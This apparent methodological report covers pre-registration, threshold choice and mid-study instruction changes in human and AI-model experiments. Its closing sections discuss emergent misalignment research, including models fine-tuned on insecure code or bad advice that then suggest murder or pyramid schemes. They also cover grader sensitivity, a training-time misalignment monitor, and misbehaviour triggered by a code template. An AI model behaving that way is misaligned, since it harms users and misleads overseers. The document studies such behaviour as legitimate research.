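Dividing δ by the number of settings is hopeless for Ought. With 10,000 combinations, a setting would have to accept 55 claims with no mistakes, and the study has only 24 true claims. A better approach is to register one percentile and test thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient, stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. Very strict thresholds accept too few claims to pass, so *ThinkJev* (2026) starts at the first threshold that accepts enough for a perfect record to pass:

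*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 5% and α = 20%, a setting must accept at least 14 claims to pass, even if none are false. Ought's best depth-2 setting accepted 11, one of them false. Even if it had been the only setting tested, its p-value would have been 0.32. A study four times as large with the same rates would accept 44 claims, four of them false, and would just pass (p = 0.044). *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) would call the smaller study "sample-limited", because its observed error rate meets the target but the sample is too small to certify it.

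Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used this approach for AI judges comparing summaries. They wanted at least 90% agreement with people on the comparisons the judges decided, and allowed a 10% chance of missing that target. They set thresholds using 500 labelled comparisons and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method met the target 90.8% of the time. Using GPT-4's stated confidence without adjustment, with a 90% threshold, met it 42% of the time. Choosing the lowest threshold that reached 90% on the labelled comparisons, without a statistical test, met it 47.5% of the time. To provide the guarantee, their method left 44% of comparisons undecided.

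### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a method that needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the average error over repeated studies, so the threshold from any one study may have a higher error. The method also requires an error measure that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The share of false claims that the judges accept meets this condition, but the share of accepted claims that are false does not, because a stricter threshold can remove true claims and leave the false ones.

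With *m* false claims in the study, the researcher takes the lowest threshold at which the number of false acceptances, *k*, satisfies

(*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1) ≤ α

With 25 false claims and α = 10%, *k* can be at most one. Ought's 23% threshold, set at the 1st percentile, meets this condition, so it would have qualified if Ought had fixed the percentile beforehand.

Precision can still be low under that guarantee. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims are false, and judges accept 10% of the false claims and 42% of the true ones. They will accept about nine false claims for every four true ones.

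The method also assumes that new claims resemble those in the study. Ought's employees wrote the study's arguments. If an AI system argued more persuasively than they did, this assumption would fail, and so would the guarantee from Learn then Test.

### Reporting every setting, or using no threshold

Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every cutoff. If researchers publish results only for the cutoffs that did well in their own samples, anyone who later combines the studies will get biased estimates of each cutoff's accuracy. Full reporting also lets readers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently choose their own threshold. But it doesn't establish which setting is the main result, so readers can still pick the best one in hindsight. Ought's maps of all its settings show how much the choice matters, but they would have been more useful if Ought had marked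 one setting in advance.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one. The earlier ten-claim example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one true and one false claim, and the true claim ranks higher in 21 of them, so the area is 0.875. With 24 true and 25 false claims, guessing gives an average area of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.083, so judges would need an area of about 0.64 for a significant result in a one-sided test.

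A score can rank cases well and still leave open where to set the threshold. Guo and colleagues found a median area under the curve of 0.886 for their generic question. With a 50% threshold, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.706. It rose to 0.822 when they chose the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. On benchmarks with validated labels, however, the 50% threshold did slightly better than the chosen one (0.721 against 0.694).

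The Brier score needs no threshold either, and it measures calibration as well as ranking. In the ten-claim example it is 0.153, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It suits an average of the judges' credences better than a low percentile, because a low percentile can give a true claim a combined credence of 30%, which adds a penalty of 0.49 even though the claim would pass a 23% threshold. With both measures, researchers still have to fix the percentile beforehand, because choosing the best-scoring percentile afterwards inflates them too.

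### A model clause

The following clause is for a repeat of Ought's depth-2 experiment with 50 true and 50 false claims, using Ought's published data as the pilot. Ought's steps averaged 7.5 judgments, so the team should first reduce those data to at most five judgments per step and check that a 25% threshold still works. If judges accept a third of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, the new study would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

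> Five different people will judge each step of each argument. If we collect more than five judgments on a step, we will use the earliest five. The combined credence for a step is the lowest of its five credences (the 0th percentile). We will accept a claim if the combined credence of every step is strictly above 25%. If any step has fewer than five judgments on the closing date, we will exclude the whole argument and report how many true and false claims we excluded. We will make these exclusions, and then record all verdicts, before anyone on the analysis team learns which claims are true. The primary result is Youden's J, with a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 0.05 level. If we accept fewer than five claims or reject fewer than five, we will keep the threshold and still report the primary result, but state that the threshold was unsuitable. We will then report the area under the ROC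 curve, ranking claims by their lowest combined credence, as a secondary result. We will label results at any other percentile or threshold as exploratory, list every setting we tried, and give a p-value from 9,999 shuffles of the labels, repeating the whole search for each shuffle.

The limit in the seventh item is five because, if judges accept only four of 100 claims, the test's p-value is 0.059 even when all four are true.

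## What happens when instructions change during a study

A registered threshold fixes how judges' credences become verdicts, but the credences depend on what the judges have read. Researchers often revise their instructions partway through a study because participants misunderstand them or find a loophole, and even a revision that improves the instructions can damage the study.

If instructions change during a study, the results from before and after the change may measure different things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labelling instructions that "evolved over the course of the project". Labellers prioritised helpfulness when rating answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the switch, but an average over all the ratings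 would not reflect either standard.

Revising the instructions can also create a false difference between two conditions if a larger share of one condition's data comes from after the change. And it leaves anyone who wants to repeat the study unsure which version to use. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers struggled to recreate the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

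### How a false difference arises

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time under the old instructions and 70% under the new ones, whether they read a debate or question a single consultant. The two protocols are equally good. But if the researchers ran most of the debates before the change and most of the consultancies after it, consultancy will look better in the pooled results.

| | Judgments under old instructions | Judgments under new instructions | Overall accuracy |
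|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Consultancy | 20% | 80% | 68% |

Consultancy appears to be six points better. This false gap equals the effect of the new instructions (ten points) multiplied by the difference between the two conditions in the share of data collected after the change (60 percentage points, or 0.6).

Collecting more data makes this worse. With 100 judgments per condition, a six-point gap gives p = 0.37, which few people would take seriously, but with 1,000 per condition the same gap gives p = 0.005. Registering the test in advance would not help, because the two sets of judgments do differ and the test would correctly detect that.

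The false gap can reverse a real one, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If debate were three points better under both versions, it would still score lower overall, at 65% to consultancy's 68%. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a real case from a marketing experiment in which an algorithm chose how many people saw each message. Response rates were changing over time, and after day eight the algorithm sent most people to message A. The running averages then gave the opposite result from the day-by-day comparisons, so the algorithm kept favouring A.

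Comparing conditions only within the same version of the instructions solves this. In the first example, debate and consultancy tie at 60% under the old instructions and at 70% under the new ones, so the false gap disappears.

The debate study by Michael and colleagues has a similar timing problem. They began collecting human debates in February 2023, but only developed the consultancy baseline in June and added AI debaters in July. The participants also changed over those months. They disclose this and checked whether a different mix of judges could explain the advantage of human debate over human consultancy. After they adjusted for which judge made each decision, the difference was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

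That adjustment accounts for differences between judges, but not for changes in the same judges over time. By the summer many judges had months of practice, and the regular feedback sessions concentrated on consultancy and AI debaters. Both would have helped judges in the consultancy condition, so debate's true advantage may be larger than the ten points measured. But the people playing dishonest consultants had also practised arguing, which would have made them harder to catch. If enough debates took place after June, comparing only the later sessions would remove most of this uncertainty.

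### How much instructions can change the answers

A ten-point effect is large, but randomised experiments have found effects of several points from changes that look trivial. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they decided whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets and read the same definitions, and only the layout differed. Some people answered both questions on one screen, and others on two successive screens. The rest answered one question for their whole batch of tweets before starting the other.

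When people answered the hate speech and offensive language questions on one screen, 26.8% of labels marked hate speech. That share was 33.5% when they went through the whole batch for hate speech first. The share marking offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Many researchers would not bother to report the change that caused these differences of about seven points.

Other studies changed what people read or watched:

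- In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some of them first watched an extra video of how the car drove, and this significantly changed their preferences.
- *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that crowdworkers who write items for datasets pick up recurring word patterns from the examples in their instructions. Adding an example to clarify a task can therefore change the answers in ways that the researchers did not intend.
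- In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of data under different procedures. The researchers used the labels to improve a reward model, which scores AI answers. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on each item, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other AI models.

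A change in instructions does not bias a comparison between conditions if it affects them all equally and each has the same share of its data under each version. But a change can affect groups differently. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites research in which how much social groups' labels differed depended on the guidelines they followed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together raised the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points, but lowered the share that people labelled offensive by six. They warn that using one fixed version for every group protects a comparison only if the version affects every group in the same way.

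### An experiment in two waves

The second human study by Recchia and colleagues shows how a change of instructions can affect an otherwise careful experiment. They tested whether an AI system could help people check its answers by suggesting what to look up. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through the online marketplace Upwork, choosing people who had done a short version of the task reliably. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-choice questions on the same four subjects as in the first study.

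For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.
3. Participants in the intervention group also read a list of suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, for example, it suggested checking the exact meaning of two Lojban verbs.
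4. They gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final probability. They were not allowed to use other AI systems.

The researchers registered three hypotheses: the intervention group would answer more questions correctly, assign higher final log-odds to the correct answers, and increase those log-odds more from start to finish. They calculated that 106 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48.

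The researchers also registered a plan to recruit in two waves, of 70 and 36 people, for logistical reasons. Three people dropped out of the first wave, so the researchers recruited 39 for the second. They had planned no other changes, but they came to think the instructions and incentives in wave 1 were deficient, and revised both.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 67 | 39 |
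| Basic pay | $17.50 per question | $17.50 per question, plus $20 for studying the instructions |
| Bonus | $100 for explaining their reasoning | $15 per correct answer |
| Written reasoning | optional | required |
| Start of the 20 minutes | before reading the question | after reading the question, the AI's answer and any suggestions |
| If they finished early | keep checking the AI's claims until time ran out | stop |

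The new bonus was substantial. Someone with average accuracy would have earned about $500 from it, on top of $860 in basic pay.

Recchia and colleagues say only the change in pay was an explicit deviation from their registered plan. This suggests the plan did not include the exact wording of the instructions. If it had, the changes to the timer and the rule for finishing early would have been deviations too. The paper prints both sets of instructions in full, so anyone repeating the study can choose between them.

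### The results by wave

| Measure | Participants | With suggestions | Without suggestions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| | wave 1 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| | wave 2 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Rise in log-odds of the correct answer | all | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| | wave 1 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| | wave 2 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

The registered overall analysis showed no significant benefit or harm from the suggestions. Final log-odds followed the same pattern (p = 0.13 overall). The separate analyses of each wave were exploratory. Taken alone, the wave 1 results would suggest that the AI's suggestions made people worse at checking its answers, and the wave 2 results that they made no difference.

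The change between waves did not bias the overall comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups within each wave. Both groups had the same instructions and pay in each wave, and about the same share of each group was in wave 2. If the new instructions had made everyone more accurate, both averages would have risen by about the same amount.

Random assignment can still leave the groups slightly unbalanced across waves. Suppose 24 of the 39 people in wave 2 were in the intervention group, and wave 1 was evenly split. About 42% of the intervention group would then be in wave 2, against 31% of the control group. If the new instructions raised everyone's accuracy by five points, this imbalance would create a false gap of about half a point. In practice, the control group scored 74% in both waves, so an imbalance would have distorted the results little. The $15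 bonus also did not visibly improve the control group's accuracy.

However, even when people are randomised within waves, the overall result can combine different effects. The overall difference of −0.17 in the log-odds measure is roughly the average of −0.27 in wave 1 and +0.02 in wave 2, weighted by the number of people in each. With 36 people in wave 1 and 70 in wave 2, the same two effects would have averaged about −0.08.

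### Did the two waves really differ?

The difference in significance between the waves does not settle whether the effects differ. Testing that requires comparing the two effects directly. Recchia and colleagues do not report this test, but their published means and standard deviations allow a rough calculation, assuming the two groups were the same size within each wave.

The effect on the rise in log-odds was 0.92 − 1.19 = −0.27 in wave 1 and 1.15 − 1.13 = +0.02 in wave 2, a difference of 0.29. The standard error of the wave 1 effect is √(0.42²/33.5 + 0.49²/33.5), or about 0.11. The same formula gives about 0.17 for wave 2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.11² + 0.17²), or about 0.20. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which gives p = 0.15.

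Final log-odds also give about 0.15. The accuracy figures are too rounded for this method, but working backwards from the p-values gives about 0.07. None of these differences is significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The study would have needed about 370 people, split evenly between the waves, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.29.

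Even a clear difference would be hard to explain. The researchers suggest that the new bonus and permission to research for longer than 20 minutes may have encouraged everyone to work more thoroughly and so hidden any harm from the suggestions. But few people in wave 2 used the extra time, and the control group did no better than in wave 1.

The timer is another possible explanation. In wave 1, the intervention group had to read the suggestions during their 20 minutes, which left them less time for research. In wave 2, the timer started after they had finished reading. But reading six suggestions probably takes about a minute, so this alone is unlikely to account for much. It is more likely that they lost time following bad suggestions, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to guide a non-expert productively. That would have been a problem in both waves.

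The waves also involved different people at different times. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers would have had to randomly assign people to the old or new version during the same period and at the same pay.

The change in instructions strengthens one of the study's findings. In both waves, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when that answer was wrong. This happened under two sets of instructions and two pay schemes, so the finding is unlikely to depend on the details of either.

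### Two registered tests that disagreed

The plan included two tests of whether the suggestions affected the rise in log-odds. The primary test, a t-test comparing each person's average rise, gave p = 0.09. A secondary mixed model, which analysed individual answers, gave p = 0.010. On its own, the mixed model would support the conclusion that the suggestions did harm.

The two methods give similar estimates of the effect (−0.17 and −0.16), but the standard error is about 0.09 in the t-test and 0.06 in the mixed model. The mixed model allows for some people giving the correct answers higher probabilities than others do throughout the study. But it treats differences in how far people move between their first and last probabilities as random variation from answer to answer.

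People did differ in this way. Individual averages for the rise had a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group, but it would have been about 0.3 if the model's standard error were right. The model therefore treats thousands of answers as more independent than they are, and the t-test is more trustworthy here.

The plan named the t-test as the primary analysis, so the t-test result is the one that counts. A better plan would also have let the size of the rise vary from person to person in the mixed model.

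### Ought's small changes

Ought changed its instructions to judges several times during its film-review experiment, in response to participants' feedback. It describes the changes as slight and says they seemed unlikely to affect the results meaningfully. The only example it gives is adding more specific guidance on "information contamination", which occurs when a judge has already seen other parts of the same argument.

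This is plausible, but even that change could have affected the verdicts. Ought asked judges whether they were contaminated and discarded the judgments of those who said yes. Clearer guidance could have led more judges to say yes, leaving fewer judgments on each step. Under the near-veto rule that performed best at depth 2, a step with fewer judgments is more likely to pass.

In the published results, raising the threshold from 23% to 29% at the 1st percentile changed only one verdict. Lowering every credence by six points would have had the same effect, so a small, uniform shift towards scepticism would have done little harm at this setting. A change that affected true and false claims differently, or that made a few judges much more sceptical, could have done more harm.

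To check this properly, an analyst would need to know which version of the instructions each judge had read, or at least the date of each judgment and each change. They could then compare credences on the same step before and after a change, so that differences between claims would not distort the result. Suppose a change came halfway through the 1,552 judgments at depth 2, and credences on the same step typically had a standard deviation of 30 points. The average shift would then have a standard error of about 1.5 points, or somewhat more because some judges contributed many judgments. That is small enough to detect a shift of five points.

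The analyst should also check whether each version of the instructions covered a similar mix of true and false claims and of the three depths. For example, if most depth-2 judgments were made later than the others, better instructions could explain part of the advantage of depth 2 over depth 0. The comparison would fail if judges had finished most steps either before or after the change, because few steps would have judgments under both versions.

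### When participants change along with the design

Changing the pay or the task can also change who takes part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this problem in its experiments on whether AI tools make software developers faster (METR, 2026). Developers list tasks they intend to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

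METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. By then, developers had come to rely much more on AI agents, and some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

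Returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR concluded that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from it were missing.

If these are 95% intervals, the change among returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. The difference between the two waves of the AI-suggestions study could easily be. The cause of the shift among returning developers is unclear because the tools had improved, the pay was lower, developers were choosing different tasks, and only some of the original group had returned. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection and that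 lower pay probably contributed. Paying a random half of the developers the original rate would have helped to separate these causes.

Randomisation did not make the comparison within the second study fully reliable either. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks, so the completed tasks in the two conditions were no longer comparable. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

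METR is considering several new designs:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could improve compliance.
- Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but it could make more developers refuse to take part. It would also make an effect of the same size harder to detect.

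METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and direct tests of AI agents. Results from any of these would be hard to compare with the 2025 estimate unless METR ran the old and new designs side by side for a time.

### How to change instructions safely

Researchers can find most problems with instructions in a pilot. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes clarifying guidelines in stages, with attention to borderline cases and the labels researchers expect for them. Researchers should keep revising until new participants stop raising new problems.

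Researchers should then freeze the instructions, give them a version number and register the full text, including tutorials, examples, screen layouts, payment terms and standard replies to participants' questions. Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting the task structure, the presentation format, whether the task asked for confidence scores, and the collection date as part of the measurement.

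If the instructions still need to change, the safest time is between waves. Researchers should close the current wave, register the new version with the reason for the change, and assign equal numbers of people to each condition in the next wave. A fault that harms participants or makes their answers useless justifies ending a wave early, but not editing the instructions while people are still working.

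The people deciding on changes to the instructions should not know how the conditions compare so far. They can look at complaints, comprehension errors and completion times pooled across conditions. If they have seen that the intervention is failing, they may revise the instructions until it succeeds, and readers can't tell whether they did. The registered amendment should therefore state who had seen which results.

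Researchers should store the date and the version number of the instructions with every judgment. Dates are useful even if the instructions never change, because annotators interpret the same guidelines differently as they gain experience, as *In Search of Ambiguity* notes. Running all the conditions at the same time prevents this drift from favouring one of them.

The analysis should compare conditions within each version and then combine the results, using weights fixed in advance, because the choice of weights can affect the result. In the study of AI suggestions, weighting the two waves by number of participants gives an average effect on the rise in log-odds of −0.16, with p = 0.08. Weighting them by the precision of each estimate, which is equally standard, gives −0.18, with p = 0.05.

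## When the subjects are AI models

An AI model does not improve with practice between sessions, and it will answer the same question a thousand times under identical instructions. Experiments on models therefore avoid some of the problems that arise when instructions change partway through a study of people. But researchers who are unhappy with a model's answers can rewrite the prompt and get new ones within minutes, and readers normally see only the last version.

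### More choices and cheaper reruns

Experiments on models involve most of the choices in experiments on people, and many others besides. Vaccaro lists 31 ways in which researchers can steer such an experiment towards the result they want. These are some that matter in alignment research:

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name |
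| Prompt | Small changes in wording or formatting can change the answers |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes answers more random, and each random seed gives different ones |
| Limits on length and time | A model with more room to reason may use a different strategy |
| Retries | After a refusal or a garbled answer, researchers can ask again or leave the answer out |
| Grading prompt | If a second model marks the answers, its instructions affect the marks |
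| Cutoff | Researchers decide which scores count as "misaligned" |

Even a routine choice about which answers to count can change the result. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which six are harmful, 60 are harmless, and 34 are refusals or gibberish. Its rate of harmful answers is 6% if the researchers count everything and about 9% if they exclude the refusals and gibberish.

Money and time used to limit this kind of searching. The second human study by Recchia and colleagues cost about $90,000 in basic pay and took several weeks, so nobody would repeat it just to try another wording. In 2023, the economist John Horton and colleagues put the cost of an experiment on a language model at $1 and the time at 30 seconds. Running an experiment with no real effect 20 independent times would then cost $20 and have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Vaccaro points out that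 ordinary AI benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and metrics leave researchers fewer choices than behavioural experiments on models do.

Collecting many answers from a model costs little, which also makes it easy to get a small p-value. With 10,000 answers per condition, a gap of 1.4 percentage points near 50% is statistically significant. But if all those answers come from the same eight questions, the gap may not appear on a new question.

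### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, to demonstrate the problem. She tested nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, and five questions. She analysed the results with and without outliers, which gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the study.

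She measured anchoring with an index that is zero when the number has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. Across the 2,430 versions, the index ranged from strongly negative, meaning that the number pushed estimates away, to above 1. Nine models offer 84 possible sets of three, and a researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

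Some of this spread may reflect real differences between the models, since one may be prone to anchoring and another not. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and does not claim to know whether language models anchor in general.

Only the treatment of outliers is a choice about analysis in the usual sense. The other five choices define 1,215 different experiments. Researchers studying people would have to make those choices before recruiting anyone, or pay to start again. Researchers studying models could run all 1,215 experiments in about ten hours for about $1,200, at Horton's price, and choose which one to treat as the intended experiment after seeing the results.

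### What to register

Vaccaro proposes a pre-registration template for these experiments. In the template, researchers give the exact model identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the date of access, the sampling settings, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If another model will grade the answers, they also give its version and instructions, and state what they will do when it refuses to grade. They list every model and prompt they will use to check robustness, and commit to reporting all of them.

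They also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts before registering one is legitimate, but readers should know about it, because the researchers may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. This disclosure may be the most useful part of the template, but it is also the hardest to verify. A complete usage log from the model's provider would be better evidence than the researchers' recollection.

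Plans can include later stages if the researchers write the decision rules beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

### Objections specific to models

Horton and colleagues argue that when an experiment costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of pre-registering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make pre-registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from rerunning an experiment until they get a good result. She compares this to reviews of published studies, where reanalysis also costs almost nothing and registration now has wide support.

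Because experiments on AI models are easy to rerun, readers need more protection against thresholds chosen after seeing the data, but pre-registration is also easier to fake. A researcher can run the whole experiment, see the result, and register the plan the same afternoon. Researchers confirm on the pre-registration template that data collection has not begun, but nobody can easily check this. A stronger safeguard would be for someone outside the team to write new test questions after the team has registered its plan.

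Others think that releasing the code is enough, because anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that the code reproduces only the version the researchers kept and leaves out the prompts and models they abandoned. Outsiders could try alternatives, but she doubts that busy reviewers will. She gives no figures on this, and outsiders have done it for some prominent results, including the one discussed below, but only after publication, when other researchers were already building on those results.

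A third objection is that any one combination of model, prompt and settings is arbitrary, so a registered test of one proves little about the rest. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of combinations and a rule for summarising the results, such as the average or the worst case. The worst case suits safety testing, but it can only get worse as researchers add combinations, so they can compare two models' worst cases only if they tested both on the same set.

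### Emergent misalignment and the choice of questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on insecure computer code and reported that it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Later researchers have reused two of their question sets. One contains eight selected questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The other contains 48 pre-registered questions, which cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

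In an online discussion of a follow-up study, a critic argued that the choice of questions had exaggerated the effect. According to the critic, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions but only 5.7% of the time on the pre-registered ones. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests had almost the same rate on the pre-registered questions, 5.2%. The critic added that Betley's team had not explained how it selected the eight questions, and that it got some of its high rates by asking for answers in Python format, which resembles the training data.

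One of the follow-up's authors replied that the dispute was about what counts as "broad". In the follow-up, models trained on bad medical advice went on to suggest starting a pyramid scheme or murdering a husband. The author considered this a large jump between subjects, while the critic thought it was all bad advice. The author did not explain in the reply how the questions had been selected. The critic eventually half-conceded that the effect was real, but saw it as the ordinary way models generalise from any training data.

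The selected questions show how badly the model can behave on subjects far from its training, and the pre-registered ones give a better idea of how often it does so. Anyone who takes the 20% rate on the selected questions as typical, rather than the 5.7% rate on the pre-registered ones, will overestimate the effect by a factor of about 3.5. The critic also cites rates of 4–5% on both sets for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. The team may have picked questions that GPT-4o in particular answered badly, which would explain why the smaller model shows no such gap, but a weaker effect in the smaller model could also explain it.

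The comparison with the compliant model is more damaging, because it suggests that insecure code had no special effect. But two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, in 104 fine-tuned models. It found 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the selected questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible.

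Pre-registration also helped to show whether the result was surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Without those recorded predictions, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone knew models generalise this way. The survey doesn't help determine whether the true rate is nearer 20% or 5.7%. The critic also made some predictions, including that models without alignment training would start to give misaligned answers after fewer training steps.

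### The choice of grader

Researchers usually have a model such as GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. By convention, they call an answer misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research of this kind needs stronger evidence. When they re-scored the same answers with different judge configurations, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That is also a factor of about 3.5, so the choice of judge configuration can matter as much as the choice of questions.

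A grading prompt can also flag answers that are not misaligned. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets and tested it on the 48 pre-registered questions. The usual grading prompt found misalignment, but many of the answers it flagged had other problems. A model trained on fantasy stories had answered a question about scuba diving with rambling fiction, and another had misunderstood electrical sockets. Hao and Andrews rewrote the prompt to exclude such answers, and the measured rates of misalignment fell. They made this change after reading the answers, so the new prompt still needs a test on other models.

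One of the original researchers responded that he had revised the grading prompt many times and checked by hand that it worked for GPT-4o. The prompt includes, for example, an instruction to set aside answers that consist of unrelated Python code. The shorter prompt printed in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lacks this instruction, although that paper uses the same thresholds. Two studies can therefore both follow the standard thresholds and still count different answers.

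He also distinguished between whether emergent misalignment exists and how strong it is. He said that reporting 15% instead of 5% matters little for the first question, but that a comparison between models can go wrong if one produces more of the answers that the grader misreads. A few unmistakable answers can establish that the effect exists, but showing that one training method causes less of it than another requires a grader and a cutoff that nobody adjusted to suit the result.

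Checking whether a result depends on the cutoff takes almost no extra work if researchers keep the raw scores. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) recalculates its results at cutoffs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 and reports all five. At every cutoff, more than 96% of the 75 training runs lowered the misalignment rate. A lucky choice of cutoff therefore can't explain the result, but the paper used the same grader throughout, so a fault in the grader would affect all five results.

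Even a cutoff chosen on separate data can be debatable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to detect misalignment during training. The researchers used four datasets to choose their cutoff, which counted a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three other datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Those low error rates don't show that 6% is the right definition of danger. Under that cutoff, and going by the critic's figures, the same GPT-4o would count as dangerous on the selected questions and safe on the pre-registered ones.

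### What later tests found

The eight selected questions are a reasonable guide to the overall size of the effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and compared the selected questions with their own 3,202 test items. The two measures ranked the resulting 104 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 for an extended set of 56 questions.

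The same study partly supports the critic. On the selected questions, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate that rounds to zero. Several other datasets had much larger effects, including 18% for one of incorrect financial advice. So narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but the original insecure-code result does not seem to carry over well to these models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, with one set of settings, so other settings might give a different result. One of the newest models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the training method altered only part of its unusual architecture.

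Test questions can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked it the eight selected questions both as usual and with an instruction to answer inside a code template.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual format | Misaligned answers, code template |
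|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The critic objected to prompts like the template because they resemble the training data. That objection is fair if the claim is that the model misbehaves everywhere. But a developer deciding whether to release this model would want to know about the 25%, and the usual questions would not have revealed it. A test plan should therefore state whether it measures typical behaviour or searches for the worst, since the two purposes need different questions.

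### When AI agents run the experiments

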